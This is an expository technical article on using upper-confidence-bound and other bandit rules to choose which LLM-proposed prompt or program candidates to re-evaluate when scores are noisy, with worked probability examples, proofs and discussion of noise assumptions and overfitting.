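# Ranking candidate solutions by upper confidence bounds when evaluations are noisy and an LLM proposes the candidates

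## Choosing among candidates whose scores are noisy

A large language model (LLM) can optimise a text, such as a prompt or a program, by reading it along with a record of how well it has performed and writing a new version. Ordinary software scores and stores the new version, then picks a stored version for the model to work on next. This procedure is called generative optimisation, and people have used it to improve prompts, tool-using agents, formally verified code and GPU programs.

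In many of these applications the scores are noisy, so scoring the same text twice can give two different numbers. The search then needs a rule for which versions to score again and which to build on. One well-studied rule comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which deals with repeated choices whose rewards are uncertain. It ranks every version by an upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the version's average score so far plus a bonus that shrinks as that version is scored more often.

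### The search loop

In *POLCA*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned the system prompt of an LLM customer service agent for an online shop. The agent chats with customers, looks up their orders, and uses software tools to change, cancel or return them. Much of its behaviour depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before every conversation. The tasks came from the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second LLM plays the customer. The researchers kept the benchmark's own prompt and optimised an initially empty block of additional instructions at the end of it. They used ten tasks for training. Each run of a task passed if the agent resolved the customer's request and failed otherwise.

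The search repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Pick one of the stored prompts. At the start there is only the empty one.
2. Run the agent with that prompt on a few tasks, and add the scores to the prompt's record.
3. Show an LLM the prompt, the conversations and the scores, and ask it for a better prompt.
4. Run the agent with the new prompt on the same tasks, and store it with its first scores.

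Suppose the agent tries to return an order that has not arrived yet, and the task fails. The LLM reads the transcript and adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to check an order's status before acting on it. Ren and colleagues' final prompt contains a rule like this, among more than a dozen others.

A *candidate*, written θ, is one setting of whatever the search is optimising, here one version of the extra instructions. An *evaluation* is one noisy score of one candidate, here a pass or a fail on a single task. The *LLM optimiser* is the model that reads a candidate with its scores and feedback and proposes a new one. A *selection* is one choice of a stored candidate to evaluate again and pass to the LLM optimiser. The *horizon*, n, is the number of selections the search will make. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues picked five candidates per round and ran each on two tasks, but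 their mathematical analysis uses a simpler loop in which each selection picks one candidate and adds one new score for it.

What the search would like to know about a candidate is its *true value* μ(θ), the average score it would get over unlimited evaluations:

μ(θ) = average over tasks of (average over repeated runs of the task of (score))

A finite number of noisy evaluations can only estimate a candidate's true score. To get an accurate figure for a finished prompt, Ren and colleagues ran each of the ten tasks ten times, which took a hundred conversations for a single candidate. A search that evaluated every proposal this thoroughly could test only a few on a limited budget.

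### Where the noise comes from

Scores scatter around the true value for three reasons. First, the search tries each candidate on a small sample of tasks, and some tasks are easier than others. Second, the program under test may behave randomly. An LLM agent given the same prompt can solve a task once and fail it the next time, and in τ-bench the simulated customer also varies. Third, the judge scoring the results may be inconsistent.

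The shop example has no inconsistent judge, because the benchmark itself returns pass or fail. It would have one if the shop asked another LLM to grade, say, how polite the replies were. The survey *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2025) describes evaluations by LLMs as often noisy and unreliable. Ren and colleagues met this problem in another test, where the search translated Python programs into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. Compiling counted for 30% of the score, unit tests for another 30%, and an LLM judge's opinion for the remaining 40%. A given translation either always compiles or always fails to, so all of the noise came from the judge.

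### Why one score each is not enough

Suppose a search produces fifty prompts, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and tests each on ten tasks. If the runs are independent, a prompt passes eight or more tasks with probability (45 + 10 + 1)/1024, or about 5.5%. The probability that none of the fifty does so is 0.945^50, or about 6%. So there is about a 94% chance that at least one prompt scores 80% or more, and on average between two and three do. Anyone who picked the top scorer would then see an apparent gain of at least thirty percentage points, even though all fifty prompts are equally good.

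If one of the fifty prompts is instead better than the rest, with a true value of 70%, it reaches eight passes only 38% of the time. About 15% of the time it passes five or fewer and looks no better than the others. It finishes alone in first place in roughly one search in nine, and first or tied for first in only about three in ten. Keeping the candidate with the best first score therefore favors lucky candidates and can discard a better one that scored low by chance.

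Statisticians call the first of these errors the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse: the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in GEPA, a prompt optimiser that returns whichever candidate scored best on a fixed validation set. They checked the returned prompts on 600 questions that the search had never used. With 16 validation questions from Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' queries, the improvement was 18.8 points by GEPA's scores but 1.2 on the unused questions. On TREC, a question-classification test, they started GEPA from a prompt that was already strong, and the corresponding figures were 25.0 and 1.6 points. With 256 validation questions, the TREC figures were 3.0 and 0.8. Most of this error comes from the first source of noise, the small sample of tasks, since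 the scoring rules were deterministic.

Random behaviour in the program causes a similar problem. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over pipelines of small code-writing models. The search scored each pipeline once. When the researchers ran the main configurations five times and averaged the results, the scores dropped by 5–7%. The pipeline that did best on re-testing had not come from the search run with the highest score.

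Scoring every candidate on more tasks reduces the noise but requires many more evaluations. If each of the fifty mediocre prompts ran on a hundred tasks, the chance that any of them showed 80% would fall below one in ten million, but this would take 5,000 conversations instead of 500. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, ran searches with 80 proposals and 300 tasks, so full evaluation meant 24,000 runs per search, and one run can involve many LLM calls. When the total number of evaluations is fixed, scoring each candidate more thoroughly also leaves fewer evaluations for new ones. In one of Hu and Tang's comparisons, GEPA found only three candidates within 1,000 evaluations when it used 256 validation questions.

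A search does not need precise scores for every candidate. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, candidates improved nearly as much when the search saw scores on a random subset of tasks as when it saw scores on all of them, though removing the scores altogether made the results much worse. Evaluations both guide the next proposals and determine which candidate to return at the end, and they argue that only the final choice requires fine comparisons among the leaders. In the example of the fifty prompts, testing the top two or three on a second batch of ten tasks takes about thirty conversations, and a mediocre prompt has only a 5.5% chance of repeating its high score. The second batch therefore exposes most of the prompts that led by luck, but it does not help a good prompt that scored badly at first, so the search also needs some reason to return to candidates whose low scores come from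 only a few tasks.

### The multi-armed bandit

Choosing which candidate to evaluate next, given the scores so far, is close to the multi-armed bandit problem, which statisticians have studied since the 1930s. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, called arms, and must choose which to play next. In the standard version, the list of arms is fixed and each arm has an unknown average payoff. Each pull yields one random payoff from that arm and no information about the others. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the original motivation to clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and each patient is a pull. In prompt search, each candidate is an arm and each evaluation is a pull.

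The gambler sees payoffs only from the arms he pulls. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that this is why the greedy strategy, always pulling the arm with the best average so far, fails. Suppose a prompt with a true value of 70% fails its first two tasks, which has a 9% chance of happening, and a worse prompt passes one of its first two. The greedy strategy picks the worse prompt from then on, because its one pass keeps its average above zero, while the better prompt is never run again and its average stays at zero. A workable strategy has to mix *exploitation*, using what has done well, with *exploration*, trying arms with too few results to judge.

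Bandit theory has two ways of scoring a strategy. *Regret* measures what the gambler lost along the way by not playing the best arm every time. Each arm has a gap, the difference between the best arm's true average and its own, and

expected regret = sum over arms of (gap × expected number of pulls).

Suppose three prompts have true pass rates of 60%, 50% and 30%, and a search gives them 70, 20 and 10 evaluations. Its regret is 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 5, meaning it collected five fewer passes on average than if it had run the best prompt every time. The other goal is *identification*, which is to find a good candidate and name it at the end, regardless of how many evaluations passed along the way. According to *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), statisticians have worked on this since the 1950s under the name "ranking and identification problems".

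Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use medicine and cosmetics to illustrate the difference between limiting losses during testing and making a good final pick. In a trial for a severe disease, the patients in the trial are the ones who need curing, so every wrong treatment counts. A company testing face creams cares only about the cream it finally sells. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict in long runs. A strategy with very low regret pulls weak arms a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the total, so it gathers little evidence against them and its final pick improves slowly. Spreading the pulls evenly makes the expected shortfall of the final pick shrink exponentially fast. With small or moderate budgets, however, strategies built for low regret can still make the better final pick.

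Prompt tuning resembles the face cream example because a weak prompt that fails a simulated task harms no real customer, and only the final prompt goes into service. Wasted selections still matter more than this comparison suggests, because an LLM-driven search differs from the gambler's problem in two ways.

Unlike in an ordinary bandit, the arms here do not exist until the LLM optimiser proposes them. Bouneffouf and Feraud describe work that treats a set of prompt variants as the arms of an ordinary bandit, and the standard theory applies more or less directly there. In the shop example, the list begins with one arm, the empty prompt. A search that ran the empty prompt forever would have zero regret in the usual sense, because it would always be playing the best arm on its list. A useful guarantee therefore needs a benchmark from outside the list and an assumption about how good the LLM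 optimiser is at proposing new candidates.

The other difference is that the LLM optimiser's proposals depend on which candidate it is shown. It can work on the next weakness if the prompt it sees already handles returns well, but it may end up fixing returns again if the prompt is poor. Each selection produces another score for the chosen candidate and a new candidate descended from it, and both can be less useful if the choice was based on a lucky score. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already described this structure in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, where they used an LLM to fix faulty programs. In their example, a search has three programs that pass 80%, 60% and 0% of their tests. It can refine the leader again or work on a less-tried program, and either choice adds another program to choose from. They treated this as an "arm-acquiring bandit",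 an older name for bandit problems in which new arms keep arriving.

Ren and colleagues released their analysis of the noisy version in March 2026 and presented *POLCA* (Prioritized Optimization with Local Contextual Aggregation) at ICML 2026. Their main theorem concerns a simplified form of the method that ranks candidates by UCB score. It bounds the average number of times the search selects candidates whose value is clearly below the best attainable value. The bound depends on the noise in the scores, the LLM optimiser's chance of making a real improvement, and the number of distinct candidates the search can store.

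## How an upper-confidence-bound score is built

After a few evaluations, a candidate's average can be well below its true value by chance. The UCB score adds a bonus to cover that shortfall, so the size of the bonus depends on how far an average of T evaluations is likely to fall below the true value.

### From a tail bound to a score

Bandit theory describes the noise by one number, the noise scale σ, which limits how widely single scores scatter around the true value. For pass/fail scores, and for any others that stay between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is always large enough. If the T evaluations are independent, then for any shortfall a,

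probability that (average ≤ true value − a) ≤ exp(−T a² / 2σ²).

The same limit applies to an average that is too high by a or more. For the prompt with a true pass rate of 70% that had to compete with 49 mediocre ones, the chance of passing half or fewer of ten tasks is at most exp(−0.8), or 45%. The exact chance is 15%, so the limit is loose, but it falls quickly with more tasks, reaching 0.03% at a hundred.

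To get a bonus out of this, fix an acceptable failure chance p and solve for a:

exp(−T a² / 2σ²) = p, so a = σ √(2 log(1/p) / T), with natural logarithms throughout.

Ren and colleagues in effect use p = 1/n², where n is the horizon. Since log(n²) is 2 log n, the bonus becomes 2σ√(log n / T), and

UCB score = average of T evaluations + 2σ √(log n / T).

The failure chance is set to 1/n² rather than, say, a flat 5% because the tail bound holds for a number of evaluations fixed in advance. In a search, that number depends on earlier results, and a candidate tends to be abandoned just after a bad run. The bonus therefore has to be large enough at every value of T from 1 to n. Adding up n failure chances of 1/n² each gives 1/n, so in a search of 1,000 selections, a given candidate's UCB score stays at or above its true value throughout with probability at least 99.9%.

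With σ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the bonus is 2.63 after one evaluation, 0.83 after ten and 0.26 after a hundred. Halving it takes four times as many evaluations. A longer horizon has much less effect, because the bonus grows with the square root of log n. Going from a thousand selections to a million raises the bonus by only 41%.

Early in the search, a score of 2.63 only serves to rank a candidate with one evaluation ahead of one with several, so the search starts by evaluating its candidates roughly in turn. The score can't be read as an estimate of the pass rate, which cannot exceed 1.

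### UCB1

Upper confidence bounds entered the bandit literature with Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. Their score for an arm depended on the full sequence of its payoffs and was generally hard to compute. In 1987 Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed a simpler class of such rules. The best-known version came later, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. They called it UCB1, and it needs only each arm's average and two counts:

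UCB1 score = average + √(2 log t / T),

where t is the number of evaluations so far across all arms, and scores lie between 0 and 1. As the lecture notes *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) point out, the word "bound" in the name reflects a shortcut. The exact upper end of a confidence interval can be difficult to compute, so UCB1 uses a simpler figure that is at least as large.

Putting UCB1's bonus into the tail bound with σ = 0.5 gives a failure chance of 1/t⁴. UCB1's formula differs from Ren and colleagues' mainly in using the elapsed time t instead of the horizon n. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) draws the same distinction between UCB with a known horizon and "anytime" UCB, which can stop at any point. Either formula works for a search with a fixed budget, because n is known. Over 1,000 pass/fail evaluations, UCB1's bonus is smaller than Ren and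 colleagues' for roughly the first 32 and larger from then on, ending up larger by a factor of √2.

The two rules also differ in how they score a candidate while the search evaluates others. Under UCB1, the candidate's bonus keeps rising, so every candidate eventually gets another turn, though at longer and longer intervals. With a fixed horizon, the candidate's score stays the same, and the search returns to it only if the other scores fall far enough. Ren and colleagues also describe an implementation option closer to UCB1 that replaces the horizon with the number of evaluations so far and 2σ with an adjustable factor β.

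Neither bonus accounts for how noisy a particular candidate's scores are. A prompt that passes 95% of the time has much steadier scores than one that passes half the time, yet both get the same bonus. Auer and colleagues tried a variant, UCB1-Tuned, which estimates each arm's variance and shrinks the bonus when the variance is low. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

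### Why bad luck does not last

Suppose candidate A has a true value of 0.6 and candidate B has a true value of 0.5. The search runs each once and scores it pass or fail. A fails and B passes with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If that happens, a greedy search, which always picks the candidate with the highest average, never returns to A, because A's average stays at 0 while B's stays above 0.

If we rank the same two candidates by UCB score, with σ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, A's score is 0 + 2.63 = 2.63. B's score depends on its next evaluations. The table shows the case that keeps B ahead longest, in which it passes every time.

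| Evaluations of B | B's average | B's bonus | B's UCB score | A's UCB score | Next selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.63 | 3.63 | 2.63 | B |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.86 | 2.63 | B |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 2.52 | 2.63 | A |

The search returns to A after at most three evaluations of B, counting the first. If B fails its second evaluation, its score drops to 2.36 and the search evaluates A next. UCB1's bonuses are small at the start, so it can take up to five evaluations of B to return to A.

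When the search overestimates a candidate, it selects that candidate again, and the new scores pull the estimate down. Ranking by the average also allows underestimates, which can last forever because the search leaves those candidates alone and gets no new scores to correct the error. The UCB score is built so that, with high probability, all its errors are overestimates. The search passes over a candidate only when its UCB score has fallen below a rival's, and the rival's UCB score falls with each further evaluation unless its scores are really good.

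A would lose its place permanently only if its UCB score dropped below B's true value of 0.5. That takes at least 28 evaluations, and with exactly 28, all of them would have to be failures. For a prompt with a 60% pass rate, the probability of that is about 7 in a trillion.

The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes an older remedy for the same problem, a rule for two arms that the statistician published in 1952. The gambler plays whichever arm has the better average so far, except at a sparse set of times fixed beforehand, when he must play the arm he has tried less. The average payoff per pull then approaches that of the better arm. A popular related rule, ε-greedy, picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the best average. If ε stays constant, the losses grow in proportion to the number of pulls, so Auer and colleagues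 shrink ε over time.

Tests of this shrinking version covered seven pass/fail problems with two or ten arms, with results averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 pulls. It was almost always the best rule when well tuned, but it deteriorated quickly when poorly tuned, and the right setting differed from problem to problem. It also did worse when there were several inferior arms of very different quality, because it explores bad arms as often as promising ones. UCB rules explore more selectively because a candidate with a poor average needs a larger bonus to get the highest score.

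Ranking by the average can still work when many candidates are nearly as good as the best. With two arms whose pass rates are 0.9 and 0.1, an example used in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), this greedy rule locks onto the bad arm at least 1% of the time and then loses an average of 0.8 passes per pull. But the paper also proves a regret bound for the rule, which depends on at least one nearly best arm never looking much worse than it is. If there are dozens of nearly best arms, they are unlikely to all start with bad luck. A prompt search may well produce many good candidates of similar quality. Ren and colleagues ranked by the average in the main version of POLCA and used the UCB score for the proof, remarking that greedy exploration is not provably optimal.

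### How often the search selects a worse candidate

For a fixed list of candidates, a short argument turns the UCB score into a guarantee. Let the best candidate have true value μ*, and consider another whose true value is lower by a gap Δ. The search evaluates every candidate once and from then on always selects the one with the highest UCB score, for n selections in all. Then

expected number of selections of the worse candidate ≤ 16σ² log n / Δ² + 3.

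To prove it, let u be 16σ² log n / Δ², rounded up to a whole number. (If u is larger than n, there is nothing to prove.) This is the number of evaluations at which the bonus has shrunk to half the gap:

2σ √(log n / u) ≤ Δ/2.

Suppose for the moment that two things hold:

- The best candidate's UCB score never falls below its true value μ*.
- When the worse candidate has had u evaluations, its average is less than Δ/2 above its true value.

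At that point the worse candidate's UCB score is less than (μ* − Δ) + Δ/2 + Δ/2 = μ*, where the three terms are its true value, the most that noise has added to its estimate, and the bonus. The best candidate's score never drops below μ*, and the worse candidate's score doesn't change without new evaluations. The search therefore never selects the worse candidate again, so the total number of times it is selected is at most u.

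The bound must also account for two unlikely events. The best candidate's score drops below μ* at some point with probability at most 1/n, which follows from summing over all values of T. The worse candidate's average is too high by Δ/2 after u evaluations with probability at most exp(−uΔ²/8σ²), which is at most 1/n². Either event might waste all n selections, so together they add at most n × (1/n + 1/n²) = 1 + 1/n to the expected number of wasted selections. Rounding u up adds at most one more, so these additions total no more than the 3 in the formula.

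For UCB1 with scores between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved a bound of the same form, 8 log n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3. With σ = 0.5, the main term of the fixed-horizon bound is half as large, 4 log n / Δ², because the fixed-horizon bonus at the end of the search is smaller than UCB1's by a factor of √2 and the bound scales with the square of the bonus. The UCB1 proof is more complicated because an arm's bonus keeps growing while the arm is not being evaluated, but the bound holds for every n without choosing n in advance.

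The gap between candidates matters most in these formulas. Halving it quadruples the number of selections needed to tell them apart. For candidates 0.3 apart, with σ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 310 selections. For A and B, which are 0.1 apart, it is nearly 2,800, more than the whole search, so it guarantees nothing until n is well above 3,000. The bound becomes useful in longer searches. Over 100,000 selections on A and B, ranking by UCB score loses at most 461 passes in expectation, while ranking by the average loses at least 2,000, counting only the one search in five that starts with A failing and B passing.

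In the example of fifty prompts, one at 70% and the rest at 50%, the search concentrates slowly on the best candidate. It always selects the prompt with the highest UCB score, which keeps the fifty scores close together. By a rough calculation that assumes the averages match the true values exactly, 1,000 selections would give the good prompt about 44 evaluations and each mediocre prompt 19 or 20. With 100,000 selections, the good prompt would get about 87,000. At the budgets people use for prompt search, a bonus as wide as the proof requires spreads evaluations almost evenly, which is one reason to tune its width.

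Small gaps make the logarithmic bound large, but they also mean that each wrong selection adds little regret. Treating small and large gaps separately gives a bound on total regret that depends on the gaps only through a minor term. For K candidates, it is 8σ√(nK log n) plus three times the sum of the gaps. This bound grows as a search adds candidates. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that once the number of arms exceeds a certain multiple of √n, no rule can keep its regret below the order of √n, on average over arms whose true values come from a common distribution. The logarithmic bound therefore applies to searches with few candidates and many evaluations. If the LLM optimiser adds candidates during the search, the proof limits selections of a worse candidate only after a better one exists.

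### Why the logarithm cannot be avoided

It may seem wasteful that the search goes on checking a worse candidate forever, even at a logarithmic rate. Lai and Robbins proved that any generally good rule has to. Their result covers families of payoff distributions described by one parameter, such as pass/fail scores, under mild conditions. As n grows, the expected number of selections of a worse candidate is at least about

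log n / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the worse candidate's scores and the best one's. This is a standard measure of how different two distributions are. If the worse candidate passes with probability p and the best with probability q,

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The theorem applies only to rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n on every problem in the family. This restriction is needed because "always select A" never wastes a selection if A is the best.

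The logarithm is needed because a finite number of noisy evaluations can never rule out that B is better than A. Suppose B has scored about 50% over C evaluations. B may really be slightly better than A's 60% and have scored low by chance. The probability that such a prompt produces C scores typical of a 50% prompt is roughly exp(−C × D). If the search stops evaluating B at that point and B is in fact better, it loses something on nearly every later selection, and the total loss is proportional to n. To keep n × exp(−C × D) small, C has to grow at least as fast as log n / D.

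For A and B, D is 0.0204, so a long search must select B at least about 49 log n times. The previous proof gave an upper bound of 400 log n. Most of the difference arises because that proof is loose and the bonus is wider than necessary. When scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, D equals Δ²/(2σ²), and the lower limit is 2σ² log n / Δ². The upper bound has the same form, with a constant of 16 instead of 2.

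Later rules close that remaining gap. Auer and colleagues' UCB2 commits to the chosen arm for increasingly long stretches. For scores between 0 and 1, its main term can be brought arbitrarily close to log n / (2Δ²), but this makes the constant term larger. Yet in their experiments UCB2 always did slightly worse than UCB1-Tuned, which has no proven bound, so a better constant in a theorem is a poor guide to which rule to run. Lattimore (2018), in *Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies*, adjusted the confidence level itself. For normally distributed noise of known variance, his rule reaches the optimal constant in long runs. Up to a constant factor, its worst-case regret is the best possible and its regret is never worse than classical UCB's.

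### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, the main alternative to UCB, is older than any of these rules. In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing each treatment with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The method starts from a prior, a probability distribution representing beliefs about each candidate's true value before any evaluations. Each new score updates the candidate's distribution by Bayes' rule. To select a candidate, the search draws one random value from each candidate's current distribution and picks the candidate with the highest draw.

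Pass/fail scores make this easy. If all true values between 0 and 1 start out equally likely, a candidate with s passes and f failures has a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, which narrows as the counts grow. After A has failed once and B has passed once, A's draw beats B's with probability 1/6. If the search then keeps evaluating B until B's distribution narrows around 0.5, that probability rises to about 1/4, because A's single failure still leaves a 25% chance that its true value is above 0.5. The search soon returns to A, as it does under UCB, but at a random time.

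In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) describe both UCB and Thompson sampling as rules whose average regret per round goes to zero. Thompson sampling has a stronger guarantee when scores are pass/fail, the list of candidates is fixed and the prior is the uniform one above. In long runs, its regret then matches the Lai–Robbins limit, including the constant, whatever the true values are. It also has no bonus to tune and avoids much of the over-exploration caused by a loose tail bound.

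In return, it needs a prior and a model of the noise, while UCB needs only σ. When a score combines compilation, unit tests and an LLM judge's opinion, as in Ren and colleagues' Lean experiments, no standard distribution fits, and people often assume the scores are normally distributed. A badly chosen prior can also bring back the problem the rule is meant to solve. If the prior gives almost no weight to pass rates above 0.5, one early failure can keep A from being selected for a long time.

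Thompson sampling would also need a different proof in the setting of *POLCA*. Ren and colleagues' proof, like the one for a fixed list, relies on a good candidate's score staying above its true value with high probability throughout the search. Thompson sampling doesn't guarantee this because its scores are random draws, and even an excellent candidate sometimes gets a low one.

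## What the noise must satisfy

Ranking by UCB score relies on each candidate's average score approaching its true value at a known rate. Ren and colleagues ensure this by assuming that every score of a candidate θ is drawn from a sub-Gaussian distribution with mean μ(θ) and scale σ. This assumption combines three conditions, and real evaluations can violate any of them.

### Three conditions in one assumption

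The noise must be centred, meaning that scores equal μ(θ) on average, so that errors in the two directions cancel. The search must also know the scale of the noise. "Sub-Gaussian with scale σ" means that for every number λ,

average of exp(λ × (score − μ(θ))) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two sides of the inequality are equal. The tail bound behind the bonus follows from this inequality. Each evaluation must also be a fresh draw, with a new random task and a new run of the program, so that one lucky score does not make the next more likely to be lucky.

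If the scores are centred and fresh but σ is unknown, the average still converges to the true value, but the search can't calculate how close it is. If the draws are not fresh, T no longer measures the amount of evidence. For example, if the evaluation software caches LLM responses and the search runs a prompt on the same task a hundred times, the bonus falls to a tenth of its value after the first run, even though the other 99 runs add no information.

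The conditions apply to each candidate separately. The proof for a fixed list bounds each candidate's error on its own, so two candidates' scores may depend on each other, for instance because both ran on the same tasks.

### Choosing σ

The value σ = 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1 follows from the general rule that half the range is enough on any bounded scale. For a judge that marks from 0 to 10, this gives σ = 5. The measured standard deviation is only a lower limit for σ, which must be larger when scores are lopsided. For example, a prompt that passes 95% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.22, but the inequality above holds only when σ is at least 0.39.

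Many searches score a candidate on a minibatch of m tasks and record the mean. If the m evaluations are independent, the mean has scale σ/√m. With T such means, the bonus is

2 (σ/√m) √(log n / T) = 2σ √(log n / (mT)),

and mT is simply the total number of evaluations. Ten tasks at a time lower the scale from 0.5 to 0.16, but each mean costs ten evaluations, so the candidate needs as many evaluations as before, apart from a slightly smaller log n. The real difference is in how often the search gets to choose. A budget of 1,000 evaluations allows 1,000 selections with single tasks and 100 with minibatches of ten, and therefore a tenth as many calls to the LLM optimiser.

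The m evaluations must also vary everything that μ(θ) averages over, including the task. If a prompt passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its true value is 50%. Repeating one randomly chosen task averages out the agent's randomness but not the variation between tasks, so the mean of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.41. With ten randomly drawn tasks, each run once, the standard deviation falls to 0.16.

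### If σ is wrong

For a given number of evaluations, the probability that a UCB score lies below the true value is at most 1/n² if the search uses the true noise scale σ in its bonus. If it uses cσ instead, the bound becomes 1/n^(2c²). At n = 1,000, this bound is one in a million for c = 1, about 3% for c = 0.5, and 87% for c = 0.1, which is too weak to be useful.

With c = 0.1, the bonus no longer prevents lock-in. Suppose candidates A and B again have true values of 0.6 and 0.5, and σ is set to 0.05. This σ could easily come from applying the standard error of a score on a hundred tasks to single evaluations. The first bonus is then 0.26 instead of 2.63. If A fails its first task and B passes, which happens in one search in five, A's UCB score is 0.26. A is not evaluated again until B's score drops below that, which would take roughly one pass in B's first seven tasks. B passes half its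 tasks, so it rarely does that badly, and in nearly all of these searches A never runs again.

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved a general version of this for rules tuned to reach the Lai–Robbins limit. When such a rule assumes normal noise of a given variance and the best arm's variance is larger, expected regret can grow as a power of n instead of logarithmically, with an exponent that approaches 1 as the mismatch widens. They also showed that very large regret is most likely to occur because the best arm does badly in its first few plays and the rule then neglects it. Ren and colleagues' bonus is √2 times as wide as that of the optimised rule for normal noise, so σ can be underestimated by about 30% before their bonus is as narrow as the optimised rule's with the correct σ.

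Setting σ too high is safer than setting it too low, but it wastes evaluations. In the example of fifty prompts, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 cuts the good prompt's share of 1,000 selections from about 44 to 24, while each of the others gets 20, which is nearly an even split. The upper bound on selections of a worse candidate grows with σ², so it becomes sixteen times as large. The noise term in the convergence theorem scales the same way.

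Ren and colleagues list as a limitation that their guarantee depends on knowing how noisy the scores are. This requirement is easy to meet when scores lie between 0 and 1, because a noise level of 0.5 always works, but using 0.5 gives candidates with steady scores a larger bonus than they need.

### Bonuses that adapt to the observed spread

Two well-known rules use the scores themselves to decide how wide the bonus should be. UCB-V estimates the variance:

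UCB-V score = average + √(2VL / T) + 3bL / T,

where V is the variance of the candidate's T scores, b is the top of a score range that starts at 0, and L is log t times a constant slightly above 1, usually 1.2. The last term guards against a misleading V. A prompt that has passed its first three tasks has an observed variance of zero, and without that term it would get no bonus.

KL-UCB uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from the Lai–Robbins limit. Its score is the largest value q, up to 1, for which

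T × D(average, q) ≤ log t.

In words, q is the highest pass rate that is still plausible given the results so far. Some versions add a small term to log t. The rule doesn't need σ and is valid for any scores between 0 and 1, not only passes and fails. In the table, each bonus is the score minus the average, with t and n both equal to 1,000.

| Average | Evaluations | Bonus with σ = 0.5 | UCB-V | KL-UCB |
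|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

*UCB-min* (2026), a study of how to combine such rules, notes that UCB-V has a better regret bound than UCB1 when variances are small relative to the range. In prompt search, that advantage may come too late. Even for a prompt that passes 95% of the time, UCB-V's bonus becomes smaller than the fixed bonus only after about 200 evaluations, and few candidates get that many.

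KL-UCB helps from the start, but its narrower bonus makes it easier for early failures to rule out a good candidate. Ten straight failures push candidate A's upper bound below B's true value, compared with 28 under the fixed bonus. A prompt with a 60% pass rate starts that badly only about once in 10,000 searches, assuming independent evaluations. Fan and Glynn show that correlation between successive scores harms optimised rules in much the same way as an underestimated variance. If neighbouring scores have correlation r, and the correlation decays geometrically, the variance of a long average grows by a factor of about (1 + r)/(1 − r). For r = 0.5 the factor is 3, so a safe σ would have to be 1.7 times as large.

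### Averages that settle on the wrong number

A wider bonus can make up for noisy or correlated scores, but it can't correct an average that converges to something other than what the user cares about.

An LLM judge that adds the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking. A bias that depends on the candidate can change it, as when a judge gives longer answers higher scores. In Ren and colleagues' Lean tests, the judge's score had a weight of 40%, so a judge that always overrated one translation by 0.25 would raise its total by 0.1. A hundred further evaluations would only narrow the confidence bounds around the inflated total. The search would still be formally correct, because μ(θ) is the average score the judge gives, and the search does find candidates that this judge scores highly.

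A small fixed pool of tasks causes a similar error. If tasks are drawn independently at random from the pool, a candidate's average converges to its value on that pool rather than on all possible tasks. If pass rates vary between tasks as in the earlier example, with half at 90% and half at 10%, the average over a random pool of 16 tasks differs from the average over all possible tasks by about ten percentage points. The bonus still shrinks towards zero, because it reflects only the variation between draws from the pool. A long search then selects candidates that happen to do well on those 16 tasks.

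Hu and Tang measured this in loops where a model rewrote its own instructions and kept the best rewrite if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. By the end, scores on a set of 16 questions were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect, which they call meta-overfitting, when an LLM repeatedly rewrote a machine-learning pipeline. Although each step trained a new model from scratch, over one run the rewrites drifted towards pipelines that fitted the training data and generalised worse.

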